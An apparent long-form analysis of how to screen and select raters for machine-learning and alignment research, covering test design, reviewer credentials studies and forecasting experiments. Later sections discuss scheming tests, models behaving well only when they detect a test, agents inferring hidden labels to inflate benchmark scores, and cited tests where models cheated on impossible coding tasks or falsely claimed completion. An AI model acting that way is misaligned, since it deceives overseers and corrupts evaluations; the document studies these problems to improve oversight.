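Choosing the hardest items makes this worse. Ebadian and colleagues found that only 66% of the items that all three of their strongest models failed were valid, compared with 93% of those that at least two models solved. An examiner who keeps the items that most candidates get wrong may be selecting items whose answer key is wrong. *Tampered ML* had one reviewer per item, but an examiner should have more than one specialist answer each item without seeing the key before using it.

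The format also makes the task easier than real reviewing. AI models were more accurate when the researchers told them that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and more accurate still when the researchers named the type of flaw. Conference reviewers don't get this information. The human checkers knew that one design in each pair was altered, so the researchers do not treat their answers as a measure of unaided human skill.

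Gold items work best when the rater's job is to check facts. To verify the dataset for their study of research predictions, Wen and colleagues chose 16 students from 30 candidates who had passed an initial screen. The students used the original papers to check details that a language model had extracted, such as whether a high benchmark score was good or bad. The researchers trained them on 50 warm-up items and used their error rates to assess their skill. A separate group of 25 experts made the predictions, and the researchers do not report giving them a similar test.

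Fifty items are enough for this kind of work. In the study, 11% of the labels sampled in the first round of cross-checking were wrong, compared with 2.5% in the fourth. If a careless checker makes mistakes at the first rate and a careful one at the second, a test that allows up to three mistakes in 50 would pass about 19% of careless checkers and 96% of careful ones. The improvement between rounds doesn't show that the warm-up worked, because in the meantime the students had been correcting one another's labels, with a $3 penalty for each mistake and a $3 reward for catching one.

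### Agreement with the organisers

When no answer key exists, the screen's organisers can answer the questions themselves and select candidates who agree with them. This is cheap, and it makes sense if the buyer only wants raters who apply its standards. As a test of competence, it can be no better than the organisers' judgement.

Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the organisers are right with probability q and the candidate with probability p, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

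pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If the organisers are right 80% of the time, a candidate who is right 60% of the time agrees with them on 56% of questions, and a guesser agrees with them on 50%. The organisers' mistakes shrink the gap between the candidate and the guesser from ten points to six. If the organisers are right only 60% of the time, the gap is two points, which is too small for any test of practical length to detect.

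A candidate who is better than the organisers does badly under this rule. Someone who is right 95% of the time would agree on only 77% of questions with organisers who are right 80% of the time. A candidate who shares the organisers' background and makes the same mistakes could agree with them on nearly every question, and would look stronger. Conferences and laboratories that recruit through their own networks are likely to attract such candidates.

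Stelmakh and colleagues avoided part of this problem by deleting the scores that candidates gave the papers. A candidate could recommend rejecting a paper that the markers admired and still pass if the arguments were good. Specialists in alignment research often disagree about which directions are promising, so marking the argument is probably fairer there than marking the verdict. But it takes much longer, and markers may still find arguments for their own view more convincing.

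### How long a test of prediction must be

An examiner can directly measure how accurately a candidate predicts which of two research ideas will perform better. But skilled people may be only slightly better than chance at this, and the experts in the study by Wen and colleagues did not clearly beat chance.

To calculate the length of a test, the examiner has to decide which mistakes are tolerable. Suppose that at most 5% of guessers should pass, and that 80% of people with a true accuracy of p should pass. These are a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.8. The number of pairs required is then approximately

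n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]².

For p = 0.6, the numerator is 0.82 + 0.41 = 1.23. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 153 pairs, and the pass mark is about 87 correct answers. The experts took an average of 9.1 minutes per prediction. They received $50 per set, and sets averaged nine pairs, so they earned about $5.60 a pair.

| True accuracy of the rater | Pairs needed | Hours of work | Cost per candidate |
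|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 94 | $3,430 |
| 60% | 153 | 23 | $850 |
| 65% | 67 | 10 | $370 |
| 70% | 37 | 6 | $210 |

The test's length varies roughly with the inverse square of the candidate's lead over chance, so halving the lead makes the test about four times as long. A vendor could reasonably ask candidates for six hours of paid work to find people who are right 70% of the time. Few would sit through 23 hours, and tired candidates would do worse towards the end. Nine pairs reveal very little about one person, because a guesser would get at least six right about a quarter of the time, and someone with a true accuracy of 60% would do so about half the time.

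The examiner can save time by stopping as soon as the result is clear. In one method, the examiner starts with odds of 1, multiplies them by 1.2 after each correct answer and by 0.8 after each wrong one, and passes the candidate if the odds reach 16 or fails the candidate if they drop below 0.21. The multipliers come from comparing a rater who is right 60% of the time with a guesser who is right 50% of the time. With the same error rates as before, the test takes about 66 pairs on average for the guesser and 95 for the 60% rater, though some candidates would need many more.

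The pairs must also be new to the candidate. Wen and colleagues discarded three predictions because the expert had already read about both ideas. A candidate working at home can also look up published results. Unpublished results would solve this, but the 35 unpublished ideas they used to test their AI system took an average of 103 hours each to carry out. At that rate, 153 new pairs, each comparing a new idea with an existing method, would require nearly 16,000 hours of research. An examiner could reuse the pairs with many candidates, as long as none of them shared the answers.

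## Whether credentials and experience predict better ratings

Among candidate reviewers for ICML 2020, publication and reviewing records were weak predictors of who wrote a strong sample review, but the candidates were few and unusually similar. Other researchers have compared reviewers' credentials with the marks their reviews received, the scores they gave papers, and the accuracy of their predictions.

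### Training and experience at medical journals

Callaham and Tercier asked reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about most things that might qualify them, including academic rank, statistical training, grants they had led and service on editorial boards. They left out publication lists, which take a long time to process and are hard to classify. Evans had earlier tried to sort the publications on reviewers' CVs into original research and other work, and achieved a kappa of only 0.40. Conferences that count only papers at named venues avoid most of this problem.

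Most credentials did not predict good reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project made no clear difference. With other traits held constant, reviewers who worked in university-run hospitals had 1.85 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. Editors judged about 93% of all reviews acceptable, so this odds ratio corresponds to acceptance rates of roughly 95% for reviewers in university hospitals and 91% for the rest. Reviewers who had assessed grants had a similar advantage, but only in writing acceptable reviews. Editorial-board members had an advantage only in writing excellent reviews instead of satisfactory ones.

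Callaham and Tercier could barely predict review quality, even with all the survey answers combined. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review chosen at random, their statistical model would rank the acceptable one higher 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Their abstract also lists relative youth as a significant predictor. In the detailed results, however, reviewers who had finished training within the past ten years did better only before the results were adjusted for other traits. *Peer Review in PLoS Medicine* (2007), an editorial in the journal that published the study, repeated the claim about youth and called the conclusions "somewhat alarming". Studies at other journals support the claim more strongly. The table compares Callaham and Tercier's study with the four earlier studies they summarise.

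| Journal or field | Went with better reviews | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (Stossel) | Lower status | High rank and reputation, which went with the worst reviews |
| Internal medicine (Evans) | Age under 40; a leading university | Many publications; senior post; editorial board |
| *BMJ* (Black) | Age under 40; training in epidemiology or statistics | Publication experience; academic post; editorial board |
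| Radiology (Kliewer) | Younger age; academic workplace | Academic rank; years of reviewing |
| Emergency medicine (Callaham and Tercier) | University hospital; grant reviewing or editorial board, in one comparison each | Academic rank; training in critical appraisal; leading a funded project |

Evans and Black both looked at publication records, and neither found that people who had published more wrote better reviews. Of the studies in the table, these two come closest to testing the publication rules that machine-learning conferences use, but they date from the 1990s and cover medical reviewing, which is different work.

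Evans found that four traits together strongly predicted whether a reviewer would write a good review. A reviewer who was under 40, worked at a top institution, was known personally to the editor, and did not know who had written the manuscript had an 87% chance of writing a good review. A reviewer with none of these traits had a 7% chance. But only 4% of reviewers had all four, and only three editors graded the reviews. The editors may also have given higher grades to people they knew.

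The reason younger reviewers did better is unclear. Callaham and Tercier suggest that they may be more motivated, spend more time on each review and have fewer competing obligations. At the *BMJ*, however, the time reviewers reported spending did not predict quality, so extra time is probably not the whole explanation.

### Senior and junior reviewers at conferences

In 2016, NeurIPS, then called NIPS, drew its reviewers from two pools, which Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) describe in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*. Area chairs nominated reviewers for the first pool, and those who accepted then invited similarly qualified colleagues. For the second, the organisers asked submitting authors to name at least one volunteer per paper. The volunteers made up 36% of all reviewers. About 70% of them were PhD students, compared with 12% of the invited reviewers. Most papers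 had three reviewers from each pool, so the organisers could compare how the more senior and more junior pools scored largely the same work.

The two groups' scores had similar averages and a similar spread, which is good evidence against the belief that students are much harsher or more erratic than their seniors. Volunteers were slightly harsher about how clearly papers were written, according to Stelmakh and colleagues, and junior reviewers reported less confidence.

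Shah and colleagues found that senior reviewers' scores varied about as much as other reviewers' scores. This is limited evidence about competence, because they analysed the scores and not the written reviews. Two reviewers can both give a paper a 2, one because of a real flaw in the proof and the other because they misunderstood it. Still, if the senior reviewers had been far more accurate, their scores should have varied less around the right answer. The similar spread therefore suggests that they were not far more accurate, unless their tastes varied more and cancelled out the advantage.

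ICML 2020 provides a more direct comparison, because its meta-reviewers rated the reviews. Invited reviewers scored 0.09 points higher on average than self-nominated ones on a three-point scale. The reported confidence intervals imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.55, so the gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the correlation between being invited and receiving a higher rating is about 0.08. This is tiny, especially since some invited reviewers were chosen because they had reviewed well at NeurIPS the year before. But self-nominated reviewers also needed two papers and some reviewing experience, so the comparison cannot show how people with neither would have done.

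The groups differed more in how they behaved. Self-nominated reviewers, mostly early in their careers, offered to review more papers than invited reviewers did (31 on average, compared with 26) and gave slightly higher scores. They took part in 54% of the discussions after the authors' replies, compared with 60% for invited reviewers.

Stelmakh and colleagues report that in a similar comparison at NeurIPS 2020, reviewers recruited from among submitting authors received only marginally lower ratings than invited reviewers. First-time reviewers received slightly better ratings that year, perhaps because people put more effort into their first reviews. Requiring reviewing experience may therefore select people who know what to do but no longer try as hard.

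Stelmakh and colleagues suggest asking junior reviewers to check technical details, such as proofs, and senior reviewers to judge a paper's likely impact. This seems sensible, but the ratings cannot confirm it because meta-reviewers gave each review a single overall rating. A senior reviewer who judges impact very well but checks proofs carelessly could receive the same rating as a student with the opposite strengths.

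### Predicting which idea will work

Forecasts of research results are easier to score because the outcome does not depend on an editor's or meta-reviewer's opinion. The experts recruited by Wen and colleagues did no better than chance. Their majority vote was right on 22 of 45 pairs of ideas (48.9%).

A fine-tuned language model that could search for earlier papers got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%). Chance could plausibly produce its seven-pair lead over the experts, which Wen and colleagues describe as large. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at about 49% to 78% for the system and 34% to 64% for the experts. The system's 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence of its ability. It also shows that the descriptions contain clues to the results, so the experts' low score can't be explained simply by the results being unpredictable. The 45 pairs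 may have been harder than average, since the system also did worse on them than on the full set.

The experts agreed with their group's majority slightly more often than five people tossing coins would. If knowledge explained the extra agreement and the experts' mistakes were independent, each expert would have been right about 70% of the time. Their majority would then have been right on about 84% of the pairs, far more than the 49% observed. The extra agreement probably came from shared assumptions that were wrong about as often as they were right. One may have been a preference for complicated mathematics, which Wen and colleagues say often misled people when the more complex idea was worse.

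The 60% accuracy of the best expert on each topic is no evidence of skill either. If five people guessed at random on a topic with nine pairs, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. To find out whether the top scorers were better, someone would have to test them again on new pairs.

The experiment also cannot show whether a longer publication record helps. The 25 experts had between 2 and 90 papers each, a wide enough range to reveal a strong effect, but each made only about nine predictions. Over nine predictions, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of nearly 17 percentage points. If the experts' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of five points, the correlation between publications and scores would be only about 0.29, even if publication counts ranked the experts perfectly by skill. With 25 people, a correlation must reach about 0.4 to be distinguishable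 from chance.

Neuroscientists did better on a different prediction test. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 people two versions of a recent paper's abstract, the original and one with altered results but the same methods, and asked them to pick the original. Participants averaged ten years of research experience and were right 63.4% of the time. The language models in the study, most of them released in 2022 or 2023, averaged 81.4%.

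Luo and colleagues also found that 66.2% of human answers were right in the fifth with the highest self-rated expertise. Each participant judged six abstracts that people had altered, so this fifth contains only about 200 answers. Its true lead over the other answers could plausibly be between slightly below zero and about 11 percentage points. Specialist knowledge may have helped a little, but it did not bring the experts close to the models' accuracy.

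The neuroscientists' 63.4% is not comparable with the experts' 48.9% in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Those experts compared two separately written ideas with no results attached, while the neuroscientists could check whether a stated result fitted the rest of the abstract. Wen and colleagues call the abstract test easy because even a small model can exceed 80% on it after training.

More recent work has focused on training models to make these predictions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on past results. It reached 77.1% accuracy on their own test, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger general model without that training. Training on past results similarly raised a model's accuracy from 51.9% to 77% in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Perhaps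 people would also improve if they made many predictions and learned the outcome each time. Researchers rarely get this practice because they seldom find out how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. If such practice is what matters, a long publication list would be a poor guide to forecasting skill, because it mostly records the ideas someone chose to pursue.

### Confidence and self-rated expertise

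Conferences ask reviewers how confident they are, and some studies let judges decide what they are competent to assess. Both practices work only if people know when they are likely to be right.

The neuroscientists rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100, and their more confident answers were more often correct. The relationship that Luo and colleagues report implies an accuracy of about 50% at the bottom of the slider and a little over 70% at the top, though they round the figures heavily.

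This makes confidence useful for weighing judgements. For example, a buyer could get a second opinion on every rating that the first rater was unsure about. Confidence is less useful for choosing raters, because a person who is always confident may be so by temperament, not because their ratings are more accurate.

At ICML, the novices who had passed the sample review wrote the best-rated reviews but rated their own expertise lowest. Their self-ratings averaged 2.83 out of 4, compared with 2.92 for self-nominated reviewers and 3.01 for invited ones. These are group averages, so self-rated expertise may still have been informative within each group. But admitting only self-described experts would have excluded some of the best-rated reviewers.

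### How noise hides an effect of experience

If experience does improve judgement, researchers may have trouble detecting the improvement because the measures they compare judgements with are so inconsistent. In 2014, NeurIPS tested the consistency of its own decisions by dividing its programme committee in two and having both halves independently review 166 of the papers. Each half aimed to accept 23%. According to *How Objective is Peer Review?* (2020), an article reposted on a blog, the two sets of accepted papers overlapped by only 43%, so one committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

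If two committees had each accepted 23% of papers at random, each would have accepted about 23% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees overlapped more than that. Their overlap implies that they made the same decision on about 74% of the papers. Random committees would do so on about 65%, because both would reject most submissions, so the real committees' kappa is about 0.26.

Decisions seem to have been about as inconsistent when NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, for which Wen and colleagues cite agreement of 75.8%.

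A researcher might judge individual reviewers by how closely they agree with one committee's decisions. Two committees' decisions correlate at only 0.26, so even a reviewer who perfectly identified what both committees were looking for would correlate with either one at √0.26 ≈ 0.51. All other correlations shrink by the same factor. If experienced reviewers' judgements truly correlated with a paper's merit at 0.6 and novices' at 0.4, the researcher would measure about 0.31 and 0.20.

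To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.6 and 0.4, the researcher would need about 220 reviews from each group. For the difference between 0.31 and 0.20, they would need about 1,300. A researcher who studied only a few dozen judges could easily miss a real benefit of experience and report that credentials make no difference.

Noise cannot explain everything, however, because random errors in the ICML ratings lower the correlation between credentials and quality but do not shrink the average gap between two groups. ICML had more than 11,000 ratings, enough to measure quite precisely the gap of 0.09 between invited and self-nominated reviewers. The meta-reviewers' errors could have hidden a larger gap only if they consistently favoured self-nominated reviewers. On the ICML form, meta-reviewers rated whether a review met expectations, and each decided what those were, so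 they might, for instance, have expected less of students and marked them more generously.

### When everyone has already passed the filter

Useful credentials can also look worthless because of range restriction. Employers face this problem when they see only the performance of the people they hired. Among professional basketball players, for example, height predicts ability less well than it does in the general population, because short people rarely get into the league.

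The effect can be large. Let *R* be the correlation between a trait and rating quality among all applicants, and let *u* be the standard deviation of the trait among those admitted, divided by its standard deviation among all applicants. If the relationship is linear, the correlation among the people admitted is

*r* = *Ru* ÷ √(1 − *R*² + *R*²*u*²).

The table applies this formula to a trait with a normal distribution, when the organisers admit the applicants who score highest on it.

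| Who is admitted | Correlation if *R* is 0.3 | Correlation if *R* is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Top fifth | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Top twentieth | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Noise reduces the correlation further. In the model that Goldberg and colleagues fitted to NeurIPS data, only about 34% of the variation in meta-reviewers' single ratings reflects the quality of the review. If a trait has a true validity of 0.5 and the filter admits a fifth of applicants, the observed correlation would be about 0.26 × √0.34 ≈ 0.15. The trait would then explain about 2% of the variance in ratings, the same share that Black found for age and statistical training at the *BMJ*. A criterion that explains 2% of the variance among serving reviewers might therefore have been very useful for choosing among applicants.

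The criterion might also have been useless, since one with no validity would produce a similarly small figure. Assuming that every weak observed effect reflects a strong true effect would repeat the overcorrection that Sackett and colleagues criticised.

Callaham and Tercier's sample was also restricted, because their journal stops using reviewers who regularly write unsatisfactory reviews and none of the reviewers studied were new. Only 7% of the reviews were rated unsatisfactory. If most poorly trained people were no longer reviewing by then, the study would show little difference between the well-trained reviewers and the poorly trained ones who remained. Callaham and Tercier acknowledge that their reviewers did not represent everyone who might apply.

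The way reviewers are selected can even make a useful credential look harmful. Senior researchers could join ICML's invited reviewers on experience alone, while junior researchers needed a record of good reviewing or a meta-reviewer's recommendation. The junior reviewers in such a pool are likely to be better at reviewing than junior researchers in general. Similar selection could partly explain why younger reviewers tended to write better reviews at medical journals, if editors recruited them only when someone had been impressed by them.

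### What credentials can still do

The studies mostly compare qualified people with one another, so they provide little evidence about the risk of dropping credentials altogether. Someone who has never read a machine-learning paper closely is unlikely to review one well. A minimum of two publications may be useful even if people with twenty rate papers no better than people with two.

Credentials are also easy to check, since a conference can look up publications automatically, whereas someone has to mark every sample review. They are hard to fake in large numbers too. People can steal identities or accept gift authorships, but someone planting a hundred raters in a pool cannot easily get a hundred sets of papers through peer review. Sample reviews are easier to fake, because a language model can write a hundred plausible ones in an afternoon.

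These advantages matter most when many applicants are unsuitable. Suppose 1,000 people answer an open advertisement and 50 of them are competent. A publication rule passes 60% of the competent applicants and 5% of the others. A sample review, independent of the publication rule, passes 80% of the competent applicants and 10% of the others.

| Screening | Sample reviews to mark | Competent people passed | Others passed |
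|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rule only | 0 | 30 | 48 |
| Sample review only | 1,000 | 40 | 95 |
| Publication rule, then sample review | 78 | 24 | 5 |

With both screens, the buyer marks 78 reviews instead of 1,000 and gets a pool in which about five people in six are competent. However, the publication rule turns away 20 competent applicants before they can take the test. If the rule were no better at picking out competent people than the ICML filters were among students, it would reduce the marking but not improve the pool. A buyer who recruits from doctoral programmes at good universities therefore has much less reason to use a publication rule than one who advertises to the public.

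Once someone has started work, an organiser can judge them by their past ratings instead. Callaham and Tercier recommend that all but the smallest journals score every review, because nothing in a reviewer's background predicted quality well enough. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, a reply to a reader, Callaham (2007) wrote that good reviewers at his journal generally stayed good for many years, but a modest share got worse, and the journal eventually had to stop using some of them. He suggested checking the scores about once a year.

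Callaham and McCulloch followed reviewers at a specialty journal for 14 years, and most received lower marks over time, according to *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard*, a guide for reviewers. The reviewers may have become less able or busier, or the editors may have come to expect more. In either case, an organiser should give more weight to recent marks than to old ones. An organiser also needs several marks from different editors before dropping anyone, because a single mark depends so much on who gives it. Newcomers have no marks, so organisers still need a credential or a sample review to decide whom to try first.

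## Deciding who is competent to judge alignment research

Many conclusions in alignment research, unlike forecasts of benchmark results, are never shown to be right or wrong, or only when it is too late to use the answer. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI system the opportunity to cause serious harm just to see whether it would. They instead study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and infer how the powerful system would behave. Raters have to judge that inference as well as the experiment.

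### What a rater has to judge

Checking an experiment mostly takes ordinary machine-learning skill. Bowkis and colleagues call work such as proofs and experiment code "crisp", meaning that people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A rater who can spot leaked test data in a vision paper can usually spot it in an alignment paper too. But some faults are specific to alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tests another model for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective) and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. The code would run perfectly, and a rater who had never worked on deceptive behaviour might miss the problem.

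A proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property that matters, is harder to judge. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on an honesty benchmark from 70% to 90%. A rater can rerun the benchmark to confirm the score, but must still decide whether the model has become more honest or has only learned to answer that kind of question. AI capabilities researchers can usually measure the ability they want, but alignment researchers want to know how a model would behave in situations they cannot safely create.

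Raters of a safety case also have to weigh many results together. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming, and each one halves the odds that it is. A rater who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent would end at odds of 1 to 1,024, or a 0.1% probability of scheming. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers therefore worthless, the probability of scheming is

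0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%,

which is about fifty times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave it at 5%, even if each of them contained no mistakes of its own.

### Views on the necessary qualifications

Machine-learning conferences treat general competence as enough. They publish some strong safety work, and neither ICML nor ICLR requires reviewers to have alignment experience. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods, and report that understanding and verifying those methods took them far less time than coming up with them would have. This gives some support to the conferences' practice for empirical work, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues are alignment researchers, so their experience doesn't show that an outsider could have checked the methods as easily.

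Others want raters who know the field. Surge AI's recruits for Anthropic needed experience in AI safety, though they proposed ideas rather than rating them. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for conceptual and theoretical work, argue that traditional journals often lack familiarity with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. A reviewer without that background might mistake an old idea for a new one. The founders still plan to rely heavily on reviewers from neighbouring disciplines.

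Bowkis and colleagues doubt that any human qualification is enough for the hardest judgements.

### Why expert reviewers might miss the errors

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does safety research on the next. This research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. They assume the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument does not depend on sabotage.

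Producing such an assessment involves fuzzy tasks, some of which are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they cannot write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues count judging proxies and weighing correlated evidence among the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They cite the luminiferous aether, which 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light, as evidence that scientists can misjudge such questions for a long time. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but it is weaker evidence that nobody could have picked out better judges at the time.

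If developers train agents on flawed human verdicts, the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or half of the total. If training reduces each kind of error by the share that reviewers catch, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would catch 9 of those 50, or 18%.

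The research has improved, because 41 errors now escape review instead of 50. But someone who still believes that reviewers catch half of all errors would see 9 caught and conclude that only 9 had escaped. For the same reason, a rater who did well when screened on human-written papers could catch a much smaller share of the errors in AI-written ones. The effect would be worse if training also taught the agent to present its mistakes more convincingly.

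Bowkis and colleagues give four more reasons why AI errors may be harder to find than human ones. Agents can make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers do not know to look for them. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to repeat one another's mistakes. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read closely, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

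In most sciences, later experiments expose many of the errors that reviewers miss. In alignment, developers might deploy a dangerous system because of a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore think that choosing and training judges carefully, giving them better tools and structuring their deliberation would help but probably not be enough. They suggest two other approaches, both of which are still unsolved research problems. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or divide a hard judgement into parts that people can check. But one of those parts might be "how relevant is this experiment on a small model?", and experts could disagree about that too.

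Bowkis and colleagues make this argument without running an experiment to compare how many errors reviewers miss in human and AI alignment papers. They are not arguing against automation, and one of the paper's authors, Geoffrey Irving, has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that applies heavy automation to alignment research.

### Benchmark-driven research as a test case

The project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues is a good test of how much of the argument applies today. They studied how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which resembles people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days,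 for about $18,000.

A rater has to check whether a score like this is genuine, which is mostly machine-learning work. The agents found several ways to raise scores without solving the problem. In the mathematics tests, they used the fact that the most common answer to a question was often correct. They also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, which fits the claim about unfamiliar mistakes. Some of the tricks also worked on separate test questions chosen to differ from the training data, a standard check that many reviewers would rely on. The researchers may have missed other tricks, but they did find these, so these errors were not beyond human review.

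One of the project's best methods scored 0.78 on small models, but its gain on a production model was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they elicited the larger model's knowledge poorly. Whatever the reason, the small-model score was a poor proxy for the production result. They could discover this by running another experiment, but nobody can yet check a claim about superhuman systems that way.

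Correlated work is already a problem. When the researchers gave the agents no particular directions, the agents quickly converged on a few approaches. Assigning each agent a different direction prevented this.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished them in 29% of samples. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear later if developers reward only outcomes. For benchmark-driven work in 2026, a buyer can reasonably use strong machine-learning raters if at least one knows how AI agents exploit a metric. Their expertise would not be enough to judge a claim that a benchmark proves a future system safe.

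### When experience deserves trust

Years in the field are a natural substitute for a test, but people learn some kinds of judgement from experience much better than others. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out when an expert's intuition can be trusted. The two psychologists came from rival traditions, Kahneman known for studying errors of judgement and Klein for studying successful experts, and were surprised by how much they agreed.

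Kahneman and Klein's "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" names two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before a blood test does. Long-term political forecasters do not meet both, and in Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated experts were no better at such forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

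Alignment researchers often learn within hours or days whether an experiment worked, so experience should make them better at spotting a broken one. But they rarely learn whether a proxy measured on today's models predicts the behaviour of far more capable models, so someone with ten years' experience may have had hardly more useful practice at judging this than a newcomer.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early-20th-century doctor who predicted which patients would develop typhoid, then felt their tongues without washing his hands. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could mislead an alignment researcher in a different way, since every good result would strengthen the mistaken belief that it also behaves well outside tests.

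Kahneman and Klein say that most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends. Evidence that is "both redundant and flimsy", such as ten papers based on one doubtful theory, tends to make them too confident.

These conditions apply to intuition, so they matter less when a rater works through a proof line by line. Raters also learn facts from experience, such as which methods have already failed. Still, someone hiring raters should ask what feedback a candidate has had, and on which kind of judgement, instead of counting years of experience.

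Statistical formulas cannot easily replace experts in judging alignment research. Formulas often beat experts where cues are weak because they apply the cues consistently. In a review of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas did better in 63 and experts in 8. But a formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome and many similar past cases, and researchers have neither for the safety of superhuman systems.

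### When the answer key is an opinion

When nobody knows the right answers to a test, the answer key has to come from people already considered experts. Kahneman and Klein note that researchers who study successful experts usually identify them by asking their peers. They consider this method sound when the peers agree and there is some evidence that their consensus reflects real success. Firefighters have such evidence because they can see whose fires spread, but alignment researchers have no comparable record for their most important judgements.

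A screening test based on opinion can select raters by their school of thought. Suppose a test has 30 questions on which all competent researchers agree and 10 on which two schools disagree. The organisers belong to one school and write the answer key, and the pass mark is 32. A competent researcher who gives the other school's answers to those 10 questions would score 30 and fail.

| Candidate | Settled questions (of 30) | Contested questions (of 10) | Total (of 40) |
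|---|---|---|---|
| Able, from the organisers' school | 27 | 9 | 36 |
| Able, from the rival school | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Weaker, from the organisers' school | 24 | 9 | 33 |

A qualifying test that favours one school of thought can pass a weaker candidate from that school and fail an abler one from a rival school. If those who pass write the next test, the rival school may disappear from the pool of raters. Inter-rater agreement would then rise, and the organisers could mistake this for better judgement.

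Requiring a publication record can also exclude competent people, because every venue prefers certain kinds of work. The Alignment Journal wants papers whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". It rejects benchmark papers without review, along with papers on training techniques that lack a principled basis and are judged mainly by performance. The journal is entitled to this focus, and it openly says that its editors' expertise influences its choice of topics. But a vendor that required a paper there would exclude many people who do good experimental work.

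### Partial remedies

An examiner who plants flaws in research has an answer key that does not depend on opinion, at least for testing whether raters can check experiments. The examiner could extend the method by assembling several papers that share one unstated, doubtful assumption and asking raters how much the papers prove together. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. This would give raters practice on machine-made errors. However, deliberately hidden errors may not resemble accidental ones, and the examiner can only plant flaws that someone already recognises as flaws.

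Questions that later research has resolved are better for testing judgement of proxies. A candidate could read about the method that scored 0.78 on small models, then predict whether it improved a production model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on completed research that they could not have seen during training. Human candidates would similarly need questions about results they had not read. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well agents predict sets of correlated events. An examiner could use the same questions to see whether human raters count shared evidence twice.

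Such tests need about 150 questions, by the earlier calculation, if good raters are right only 60% of the time. There may not be that many suitable replications, and all of them concern today's systems. A person who predicts their results well may be no better than others at judging results about superhuman systems.

A panel drawn from rival approaches can remove contested questions from the answer key. In the example above, both able candidates would then score 27 and the weaker one 24. The test would no longer measure anything the schools disagree on, and it would still contain any mistake they share. For contested questions, the panel could ask candidates for the best objection to their own view and have a member of the rival school mark it.

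Rival experts can also help evaluate a finished safety assessment, but people may keep their doubts to themselves once a group favours a conclusion. Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which team members imagine their plan has failed and spend two minutes writing down why. Panel members could do this before approving an assessment.

### How funders, fellowships and journals choose reviewers

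The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a large recent example. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), published for applicants, explains its two-stage review. Experts called Research Sponsors first assessed short applications for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and a proposal had to pass on all five. The sponsors then helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decision. The institute kept sponsors off the panel "to avoid advocacy bias", since they might favour projects they had helped shape.

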